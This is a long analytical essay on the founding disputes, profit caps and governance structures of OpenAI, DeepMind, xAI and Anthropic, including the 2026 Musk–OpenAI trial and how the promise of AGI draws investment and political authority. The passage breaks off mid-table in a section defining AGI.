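Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted Musk's terms. Then, on 20 September, Sutskever e-mailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman, under the heading "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that they were willing to give up shares and personal control, and to make themselves "easily firable", if that was what it took to work with Musk. But his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", which he had told them he didn't want. He had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, while saying that he hated the job. They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI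 dictatorship", so they saw no sense in a structure that would let Musk become the dictator instead.

Negotiators have good reason to put forward their noblest arguments, but Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and acted as a go-between, had recorded the same objection three weeks earlier. According to her notes, Brockman and Sutskever's one non-negotiable demand was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. In the e-mail, they also admitted that the idea of "financial return 2-3 years down the line" had been driving their decisions, and that they hadn't pushed Musk on control because they thought their shares were good enough. That admission makes the rest of the e-mail easier to believe, but it is also evidence that money had already distorted their judgement once.

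They also told Altman that they couldn't fully trust his judgement because "we don't understand your cost function", meaning that they couldn't tell what he was trying to achieve. They said his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing. "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" they asked, and how did it connect to his political goals? Altman evidently puzzled his co-founders nine years before VandeHei called him a mystery.

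Musk replied within ten minutes. He had "had enough", and would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who was paying for their start-up. Altman replied the next morning with one line, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!", without answering either of the questions about his motives. Zilis told Musk that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever and was taking ten days away to decide how much he wanted to work with them. According to a press history quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, Altman made a "secret handshake deal" with the two men, who would let him have the title of chief executive if he promised to resign in certain circumstances.

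### Tesla as the "cash cow"

Musk's next idea was to fold OpenAI into Tesla, his car company. The phrase that OpenAI should "attach to Tesla as its cash cow" came from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had left OpenAI for Tesla, though the judge's order credits it to Musk. Karpathy wrote to Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI was "burning cash" and could not compete with Google on donations. He argued that a for-profit version would need a product, which would distract it from research, and that its investors might push it in the wrong direction. He thought Tesla could sell enough self-driving cars to pay for AGI. Musk forwarded the message with the comment that "Andrej is exactly right", but he gave the plan only a small chance of working as a counterweight to Google.

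Sutskever and Brockman had objected to Tesla's involvement months before. In "Honest Thoughts" they pointed out that Tesla had a duty to maximise returns for shareholders, which did not fit OpenAI's mission. Critics later raised the same objection about OpenAI's own investors.

Musk left the board in February 2018. By March, Altman was telling Microsoft about a new commercial venture, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered in an internal message whether the big donors knew about it. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that its leaders could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Scott had no stake in the quarrel with Musk, so his surprise is decent evidence that, at the time, OpenAI's plans looked like a change of direction to an informed outsider.

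### Brockman's journal

Brockman was much blunter in his journal than in his e-mails. In one entry he called the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon", wondered whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick, and asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Reports have dated this line differently. The judge, who cited it as Exhibit 46, dated it to September 2017, during the negotiations over Musk's terms and well before the November notes about honesty. Brockman added that accepting those terms "nukes two things: our ability to choose" and "the economics", though he qualified the first by saying they might be able to overrule Musk.

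In the same month, Brockman joined in telling Musk that his terms were a danger to the world, and told himself that accepting them would mean giving up freedom and money. Both can be true, and Brockman did acknowledge the money in the e-mail. But anyone who reads only the e-mail may overestimate how much the danger to the world mattered to him.

On 6 November he wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", their term for a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. He wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie", and that "the true answer is that we want him [Musk] out". He expected a nasty fight, in which Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him" about still wanting a for-profit company, just without him. He also wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit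 from him" by converting it without him, and that doing so would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Days later, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

The judge thought a jury could take these notes as a sign that Brockman meant to deceive. OpenAI replied with *The truth Elon left out* (2026), which printed longer extracts. OpenAI says Musk had demanded that Brockman and Sutskever "commit" to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats and promising not to quit for some time. It says Brockman was asking himself whether he could honestly agree, and that he decided he couldn't and never did. The longer text supports OpenAI's account, because straight after the line about a lie, Brockman drafted something truthful to tell Musk instead, that "right now we have these concerns" and that they wanted to see how fundraising went. He also ranked his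 options, with a well-governed for-profit company first, a well-funded nonprofit second and quitting third.

But the longer text doesn't clear Brockman. In September 2017 he told Musk through Zilis that he would like to continue with the nonprofit, and in January 2018 he wrote to Musk that OpenAI must "try our best to remain a non-profit", because "our biggest tool is the moral high ground". In between, he wanted something other than a nonprofit. OpenAI insists that this preference "was not a secret", yet Brockman expected Musk to accuse them "correctly" of hiding it. He seems to have been undecided, uneasy about lying, and less open with Musk than he thought he should be. In its reply, OpenAI didn't discuss the line about $1 billion.

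The same notes show that Brockman also wanted to beat Musk, a motive separate from money or humanity that neither side emphasized. Musk had told them that nobody would give them $10 billion, and Brockman wrote that if they got it they would have "shown him that we can outperform him". Altman comes across as oddly flexible. As Brockman recorded it, Altman cared most that Brockman and Sutskever stay motivated, and if a nonprofit wouldn't make them happy, "let's figure out the b-corp".

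In March 2019 Altman wrote to Musk that OpenAI had created a company with capped profits, whose investors were clear "that they should never expect a profit". An OpenAI witness testified that the cap was "north of $250 billion", and the judge found no sign that Altman had told Musk the figure. The message wasn't false, because a company can warn investors that they may lose everything and still promise them a fortune if they don't. But it would have misled most readers about how much investors could make.

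### Thirty billion dollars

Brockman testified on 4 May 2026 that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion. Newsday (2026) reported that he had invested none of his own money. OpenAI was by then worth $852 billion, so he owned about 3.5% of it. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo read him the line about $1 billion and asked why he had not given most of the rest to the nonprofit (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026).

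Brockman defended the stake as the product of "blood, sweat, and tears". *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake* reports that Molo asked him several times whether he was "morally bankrupt", a phrase from his own journal, and that he said he didn't think so. He said the entry about stealing the nonprofit referred to voting Musk off the board, which he and Sutskever had considered and decided against. That fits another line in the notes, in which Sutskever felt that "morally" they should not kick Musk out. It fits the entry itself less well, since Brockman's next words there were about converting to a for-profit company.

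OpenAI at first paid Brockman partly with a $10 million stake in Altman's family office, which manages Altman's personal wealth. Musk learned of this only when he asked in 2017. Brockman therefore had a financial tie to Altman when Altman and Musk both wanted to be chief executive.

The record doesn't show that Brockman would have done the work for nothing, or that he plotted to get rich behind a charity. In 2017 he wanted to be very rich, and he now is. But if he had wanted only the money, he would have had no reason to worry about moral bankruptcy in a notebook, and he could have been more careful about what he wrote. He has kept his shares, though, and a founder who had come to think of the money as incidental could have given most of them away.

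### What Musk wanted

OpenAI (2025) told the court that Musk was "a frustrated commercial competitor" who wanted to slow it down. Musk owned xAI by then, so a victory that removed Altman and Brockman would have hurt a rival as well as righting a wrong. Michigan Public's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that Musk "did try to kill" OpenAI by launching a competitor and trying to poach its staff.

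The documents from 2017 show that Musk wanted control. Some of the more colourful evidence depends on his opponents' memories. Altman told the jury that Musk promised to keep control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so. When the others asked what would happen to that control if he died, Musk said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children". Altman calls the moment "hair-raising" in Bloomberg Law's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Brockman testified that Musk needed $80 billion to build a city on Mars. He also recalled Musk saying that he would build AGI at Tesla in secret because "the shareholders wouldn't like it", according to *Open AI's direct examination of Brockman is pretty sedate so far* (2026).

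Greed alone doesn't explain Musk's behavior well. OpenAI says it offered him shares in its for-profit arm more than once and he declined. He kept paying the rent on OpenAI's offices until September 2020, more than two years after he left the board, and he asked for any damages to go to the nonprofit. His fear of DeepMind also seems real. He told Brockman in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". But he responded by asking for control himself, as Cowen's account of mutual mistrust would predict. Thezvi, who elsewhere finds Altman "inconsistently candid", thinks Altman's version of the falling-out is more accurate.

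### What private papers can settle

Opposing lawyers chose most of these passages, and their choices can change the meaning. Musk's lawyers quoted notes of a September 2017 call to show that he wanted OpenAI to remain "essentially" a "philanthropic endeavor". In the fuller notes, Musk was asking how to "transition from non-profit" to a B-corp or an ordinary company that was essentially philanthropic. He also said that the nonprofit should continue "in some form", so he wasn't proposing to abolish it, but the short quotation left out the transition, which was what the parties were arguing about. OpenAI replied with its own extracts, and it had just as much reason to choose ones that helped its case.

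People write down wishes in journals that they never act on, and we can't tell from a single line about $1 billion how much that wish mattered compared with fear of Musk, hope for humanity or the desire to beat Google. But the notes make it hard to believe that personal wealth played no part in the founders' thinking about OpenAI's structure, or that they talked about the dangers of AGI only in public.

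These papers concern four founders of one company, mostly in 2017, when the sums at stake were tiny by today's standards. They aren't evidence of what Hassabis or Amodei writes in private, and critics who treat Brockman's journal as evidence about the whole industry are going too far. It would be just as wrong to assume that the other companies' papers would look better.

### The verdict

On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late. The jury took about two hours, and the judge immediately adopted its advisory finding, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. She also dismissed the claim against Microsoft. The verdict form covered only the time limit, according to The Decoder (2026), so the jury never decided whether Altman and Brockman had broken a promise.

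Both sides have since claimed more than that. Musk wrote that the two men had plainly enriched themselves "by stealing a charity" and that the only question was when they did it. OpenAI calls his lawsuits "baseless" and says that the jurors found against him after "carefully weighing all the evidence", although the jurors could not say on the form what most of that evidence proved. The finding on timing may slightly weaken the charge of secrecy, since much of the argument about dates was about when Musk knew, or should have known, what OpenAI was doing.

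Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, because he thought the ruling would set "a precedent to loot charities" (*Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, Washington Examiner, 2026). OpenAI says on its website that the court "has affirmed" the verdict, which may mean only that the trial judge adopted it.

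## What happened to the company structures meant to limit profit?

Brockman's journal is evidence of what one founder wanted, but the structural version of the criticism doesn't depend on anyone's wishes. Several founders expected commercial pressure and set up legal arrangements to resist it. The best available test of the structural criticism is what happened to those arrangements once they stood in the way of a lot of money.

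### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which has no owners and cannot pay out profits. In March 2019, it announced a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control because it had decided that it needed billions of dollars for computing (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn up to a fixed limit, and the nonprofit would own everything above it.

OpenAI took some care to put its mission ahead of profit. Investors and employees signed agreements, with the key terms in big purple boxes, accepting that the mission came first even if it cost them their whole stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake, and those who did couldn't vote when the investors' interests and the mission might conflict. OpenAI said it was committed to the mission "legally and personally", but added that it might update the structure "as the world changes".

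OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. If an investor's $10 million stake grew to $5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $4 billion. But if the stake grew to $900 million, still 90 times the original investment, the nonprofit would get nothing from it. TechCrunch made much the same point at the time, and reported worries that OpenAI would end up like any other AI start-up. OpenAI expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors. The cap was therefore mainly a rule for a future in which AGI made enormous sums, and it did little to limit ordinary profit.

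OpenAI expected later investors to accept lower limits. Microsoft, which invested in July 2019, was not part of the 100-fold round, Fortune (2019) reported. According to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, OpenAI negotiated each later cap with the investor, and Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now". A nine-fold cap would have been a serious limit, because the same $10 million could have earned at most $90 million and the nonprofit would have received the other $4.91 billion of the $5 billion. But The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had changed its rules so that the 100-fold cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate it would double in about four years and pass 600-fold in ten. OpenAI made this change before the cap was known to have reduced any investor's returns.

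OpenAI dropped another of its 2019 intentions sooner. It had written that it was focusing "exclusively" on new technology rather than commercial products, and that it hoped to work out how to pay investors only after creating safe AGI. In June 2020 it began selling access to its language models.

### The board fires Altman

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors had the legal right to do this. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars and had no vote, but it offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

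Critics often go a bit too far by describing this as the moment when money beat the mission. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that an independent review found the board had acted over a breakdown in trust, not over safety. The directors weren't blocking a dangerous product or defending the profit cap. They also explained themselves badly, and some employees may sincerely have thought the directors were wrecking a good organisation.

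Still, the charity had little control over the company, because its directors couldn't dismiss the chief executive. They had legal authority, but the company's value lay in people who could leave and in computers that belonged to Microsoft, and the corporate structure gave them no power over either.

### What the nonprofit got for giving up the cap

OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of Delaware charities, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". She and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, objected, and in 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

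OpenAI completed the conversion on 28 October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The conversion removed the cap on investors' returns, and every investor now holds ordinary stock.

Published figures for who owns OpenAI differ, mostly because they measure different things. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the foundation's stake when the restructuring closed at 26%, worth about $130 billion, Microsoft's at roughly 27%, and everyone else's at 47%. These figures imply a company worth $500 billion and are consistent with the $135 billion given for Microsoft's stake in SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). The "over $100 billion" that some reports give for the nonprofit's stake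 is a minimum that OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), announced in September in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*, before the deal was final. The 49% that older reports give for Microsoft was its reported claim on profits under the capped structure, not a share of the company, as The Decoder explains. Brockman testified in May 2026 that the foundation's stake was worth as much as $200 billion, according to Local News Matters. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, a 26% stake would have been worth about $222 billion, so either he was rounding down or new investors had diluted the foundation's stake.

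Whether the nonprofit made a good trade depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old agreements entitled investors and employees to $1 trillion in total before the nonprofit received anything. This figure is hypothetical because OpenAI hasn't published the real one.

| What OpenAI ends up being worth | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
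| $500 billion | nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The nonprofit does better with shares below about $1.35 trillion and worse above it. The foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. From a starting value of $500 billion, and with no new shares issued, OpenAI would have to be worth more than $5 trillion. The warrant might therefore restore some of what the nonprofit loses in the bottom row, but OpenAI promises only "significant additional equity", so outsiders can't tell how much.

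Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, argues that the deal gives the nonprofit major resources "before AGI arrives", beginning with a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. This is an advantage, because under the cap the nonprofit might have waited decades to receive any money. A charity that doubted AGI would ever come should have gladly taken the shares. But OpenAI's mission is about what happens if AGI does come, and in that case the old terms would probably have given the public more.

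### The attorneys general's conditions

The two states got commitments about control in return for not objecting. The foundation alone appoints and removes the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board, and within a year a second foundation director also had to be off that board.

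The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) has some gaps. The foundation keeps its powers only while it holds a special class of stock, which its own board may decide to give up. OpenAI must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before a change of control or mission, which leaves the attorney general time to go to court but doesn't provide a veto.

When the deal closed, seven of the foundation's eight directors also sat on the company board they were supposed to supervise. California addressed this overlap with annual training on the duties they owe to each organization. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals, but says of the shared directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the foundation's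 board in September 2026, but without a vote on the company's board. Under OpenAI's procedures, Altman or someone he designates still ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

The critic Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that OpenAI's foundation only appears to be in charge, because he saw no sign that it had ever made the business follow its values. He overlooks November 2023, when the nonprofit's board tried to do so by firing chief executive Sam Altman. But Altman returned within days and most of the directors who had fired him left, which tends to support Weissman's view.

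OpenAI's history supports the structural claim about profit but only partly supports it about control. The company dropped its limit on profit when the limit became expensive. The nonprofit kept legal control because two elected officials had the power to insist on it, which suggests that people who aren't subject to commercial pressure can resist it. But the settlement may not last. A scholar quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the states to modify the settlement in the event that the structure spoiled its stock market debut.

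### DeepMind and xAI

DeepMind's founders wanted a limit but never got one. After selling the company to Google in 2014, Demis Hassabis and his colleagues spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure. The options they sought included a form that nonprofits use. They thought no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Google had been covering DeepMind's losses of hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

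This is perhaps the clearest case for the structural claim, since the founders asked for less corporate control and the owner's refusal was final. The claim doesn't require anyone at Google to have been greedy, because few companies would spend billions on a laboratory and then give up the right to direct it.

Elon Musk's xAI had a weaker restraint and dropped it quickly. Musk set it up in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, a company with a public purpose. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had given up that status by May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. xAI didn't have to satisfy any attorney general, because it had never been a charity. The change probably made little difference to how xAI ran, which is a reason not to expect much from benefit status alone.

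### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders tried to restrain the company by dividing the power to choose its directors, and never capped anyone's profit. It is a public benefit corporation, and in 2023 it added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees who have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic says it designed the trust for decisions whose consequences "reach far beyond Anthropic". *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the special stock that lets the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors. They now elect four of the seven, and they choose their own successors.

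Anthropic's trust has the right to choose a majority of the company's board, but one of its four seats had been empty since May 2026, according to loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Dario Amodei, who as chief executive could break a tie. The trustees could have secured a majority by filling the seat, but they still had not done so in late October.

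The company's stock market filing of October 2026, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, added a new centre of power. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes most of the five classes of stock that it creates:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | At most 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
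| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust | Elects most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | No |

Anthropic's trust picks four directors, and the founders pick the other three by majority. Anthropic warns buyers of its Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". The founders' special share lapses when fewer than three of them have remained in the arrangement for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which make it harder for outside shareholders to take over the board quickly.

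The trust's power also has limits. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. TechCrunch found a further check in the filing, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). When the trust chooses one particular director out of its four, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to a vote of employees. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee.

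The founders could have a majority of the board, made up of three directors of their own and a fourth whom the employees would protect. This seems to be what the blogger Mowshowitz means in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) when he concludes that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust. OpenAI's employees overturned their board's decision in 2023 by threatening to leave. Anthropic has given its employees a formal vote, though on a narrower question.

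It is harder to establish who can abolish the trust. Before the filing, loops found nothing in Anthropic's corporate charter that let other shareholders override the trust, but suspected that the trust's unpublished agreement did. Fortune had reported in June that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement. Four days before the filing, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) still described the trust's terms as undisclosed. Companies should publish the rules for removing any safeguard they ask the public to rely on.

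The trust also depends on who serves on it. Its members in October were Neil Shah, who works in global health; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, a security expert; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in his interview with Stokel-Walker. Neither the trustees nor Anthropic has announced any case of the trustees overruling management, so outsiders don't know whether the trust would restrain management where OpenAI's board did not.

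Anthropic's contracts already put it under commercial pressure. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. Regardless of who appointed its members, a board that wanted to hold back a profitable model would have to consider that money.

### Money or command

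What Anthropic's founders chose to keep in the public offering is also evidence of what they value. At the offering price of $83, each founder's roughly 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion. Each has pledged to give away 80% of that, which would leave about $4 billion. They have kept the votes through a special share, which lets them go on directing the company even after giving away nearly all their stock. Rijo adds that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

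If they keep the pledge, greed is a poor explanation for their behavior, and they compare well with Brockman, who kept a stake of similar size. But their choice is what one would expect from people who want control, whether for its own sake or because they don't trust anyone else with powerful AI.

Keeping control doesn't appear to have cost them much either. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that benefit status might make some investors discount the stock. But Anthropic sold its shares above the expected price range, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Investors evidently didn't expect the trust to limit their profit, or didn't mind if it did.

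### Could a charity have paid for the computing?

The companies' main defence is that building AGI costs more than any charity could raise, and their arithmetic is right. OpenAI announced $1 billion in pledges in 2015 but received roughly $130 million in donations. Microsoft later put in more than $13 billion. Anthropic priced its shares in November 2026 and, by the time the offering closed, had raised nearly $92 billion before fees by seling new shares (Anthropic, 2026). To match that, a charity would have needed more than 15% of the roughly $590 billion that Americans gave to all charities in 2024.

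OpenAI needed investors, but that doesn't show it had to offer them unlimited returns. Microsoft invested billions under the capped structure. The best evidence that the cap had become an obstacle is that SoftBank made $22.5 billion of funding conditional on the restructuring, as SiliconANGLE reported. Even this is ambiguous, because an investor who sees that a company is willing to rewrite its rules has good reason to insist that it do so.

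The need for money also follows from a decision to race. Along with the 2025 conversion, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of computing from Microsoft, according to Fortune (2025). The computer scientist Stuart Russell, testifying for Musk, said that the rewards for being first are so large that "each company feels that it needs to be in this race". He accepted under cross-examination that the same incentives would apply to Musk if Tesla were building AGI. A charity could have afforded safety research, or tools built for one scientific task, but not to compete with the leading AI companies. The defence that OpenAI needed the money will therefore convince people who think it vital for a careful group to be among the leaders, but not those who think the race is the danger.

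The defence based on the cost of computing doesn't explain why the owners divided the gains as they did, for example why Brockman's share should be worth $30 billion, or why the foundation got 26% of OpenAI rather than 40%.

### Choices that cost money

Company structures do not explain everything, because companies sometimes turn down money. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would misuse it, and released it in stages over nine months. Sceptics called this a publicity stunt. The decision did bring publicity, and OpenAI gave up little revenue because it had no product to sell.

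In 2022, Anthropic had a working version of Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but held it back, partly for fear of setting off a race. ChatGPT then became the best-known AI product in the world, and the delay may have cost Anthropic a fortune. The decision is good evidence that Anthropic would sacrifice profit only if it expected that loss, and hardly anyone in 2022 expected chatbots to become so popular. Anthropic released Claude the following March, after the race had started.

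By 2026 Anthropic's promises had become more conditional. In Mowshowitz's reading of its stock market filing, the company will accept evaluators inside the company whatever its competitors do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Lawyers write such filings to avoid lawsuits, so the bland language doesn't prove that the company's intentions changed. But investors were the people who most needed to know about any profit the company meant to give up.

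Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department is the best evidence of a costly choice. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and fire on targets without human involvement. The company had a contract worth up to $200 million, and the department had threatened it with consequences worse than losing the contract. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then sanctioned the company under two supply-chain laws.

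Sceptics reply that the contract was small beside Anthropic's other business, and that the company had been selling to the military willingly and objected to only two uses. They add that the quarrel made Anthropic popular, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps within days. But Anthropic could not have counted on that when it refused, and a government blacklisting can frighten off customers worth far more than one contract, so a company that cared only for profit would probably have signed.

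OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the break. Altman said it contained similar limits, which critics doubted. Either way, the military still had a supplier and a rival got the business, which fits the structural argument about what happens when one company shows restraint. The refusal is also weaker evidence against a wish for power than against greed, because Anthropic was insisting on its right to decide what a government may do with its technology.

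## How does the promise of AGI bring in money and authority?

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, eleven months before OpenAI began selling access to a model. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which OpenAI explained that it needed a lot of money for computing but that building a product "would mean changing our focus". It would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" instead. So Microsoft was paying largely for a share in something that didn't exist yet.

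The functional claim tries to explain deals like this one. Some sociologists argue that promising a technology can help bring it about by attracting money, skilled people and public standing. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) applies their work to AGI. OpenAI's founders admitted in private that their mission helped them recruit, and the researchers who joined made the mission more believable to the next investor. Insiders can get caught up in the promise too. Hanna and Bender recall that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, led chants of "Feel the AGI!" around the office, where presumably few investors were present.

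The promise of AGI most clearly brings in money when a company has nothing else to sell. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded a start-up that planned no product before a safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. By March 2025 it was worth $30 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the AI Now Institute cites. It is harder to tell how much the promise of AGI influenced Masayoshi Son. He said at President Trump's press conference in January 2025 that AGI was coming "very, very soon", and three months later his company, SoftBank, led a funding round of up to $40 billion for OpenAI. But ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users by then, so he also had an ordinary business reason to invest.

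### Why the excitement lasts

Hype about a new product usually fades once people can see whether it works. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) uses the term "deep hype" for promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time, which hardly anyone can check now. A company that promises a better insulin fails visibly if the drug doesn't work, but one that promises AGI can revise what AGI means, what it will be good for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. Belsunces Gonçalves adds five uncertainties about AGI's effects (on government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics) and argues that investors and executives can use each to keep attracting attention and money.

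The promise of AGI suits venture capital. A venture fund expects many of its investments to fail and needs a few to return many times their cost, so it may prefer a huge, vague prize to a modest, definite one. Belsunces Gonçalves notes that Altman spent more than half his career in venture capital, where investors openly encourage founders to overpromise.

The paper is theoretical, and its examples are statements that the author picked to illustrate the idea. It also treats AGI as technically infeasible. Much of the argument depends on that assumption, because any promise will look like hype if you have already decided that nobody can keep it. The predicted dates are also less vague than the theory requires. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and Hassabis has said that it "will begin to happen in 2030". If we can agree on what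 AGI is, we will be able to check both predictions fairly soon.

### How AGI ends an argument

People can also use the promise of AGI to win political arguments. The AI Now Institute argues that this promise cuts off debate about AI's drawbacks, because AGI's defenders can set an unlimited future benefit against any present harm. If AGI has the best chance of solving climate change, as Eric Schmidt says, then the emissions from data centres seem worth accepting. The institute objects that people who sold technological fixes in the past at least had to show how they would work. Meanwhile, slower responses to climate change, such as international agreements and help for people who have lost their homes, drop out of the discussion.

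Claims that AGI is inevitable have a similar effect. If another company will build it anyway, there seems little point in objecting to any one company or data centre. The institute thinks this gives governments an excuse "to sit on their hands" about the AI that people already use, while helping their own companies get ahead. It says the Biden and Trump administrations both did this.

Schmidt's reasoning is seriously flawed because he skips questions that anyone would ask about an ordinary investment, such as how likely the benefit is, how much sooner the spending would bring it, and whether something cheaper would do. But a supporter of AGI who answered those questions would have a respectable argument, and the institute says little about what a good answer would look like.

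Some officials have cited the promise of AGI in asking for public money. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, reports that a US commission on relations with China urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, with surprisingly little justification. Aguirre also thinks that companies use the race with China to resist regulation, sometimes in ways that make no sense. For example, Meta has argued that America must keep its lead in technology and that Meta should therefore release its most powerful models openly, which would also give them to America's rivals.

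The AI Now Institute finds a precedent in the 1980s, when the US government spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative. Its backers promised new military capabilities and feared that Japan would come to dominate AI. The programme shows that a grand promise and a foreign rival can attract public money, but they couldn't sustain the funding after it failed to meet its own goals. The promise of AGI hasn't won every argument since then either. For example, the White House restricted or delayed access to frontier models.

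### What would count as AGI?

According to the institute, the term AGI dates from 1997, when it distinguished broad machine intelligence from the "expert systems" of the time, which followed hand-written rules and worked only in narrow fields. Most researchers then lost interest in the idea until companies such as OpenAI revived it in the 2010s. The term can now mean very different machines. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, describes an especially demanding version that includes consciousness and emotions, while Aguirre's version combines three abilities he calls autonomy, generality and intelligence.

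| Definition | What a system must do | A case that shows its limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | It could qualify without ever making a scientific discovery |
| Hassabis | Have all the cognitive capabilities of the brain | It could fail after taking over most paid work |
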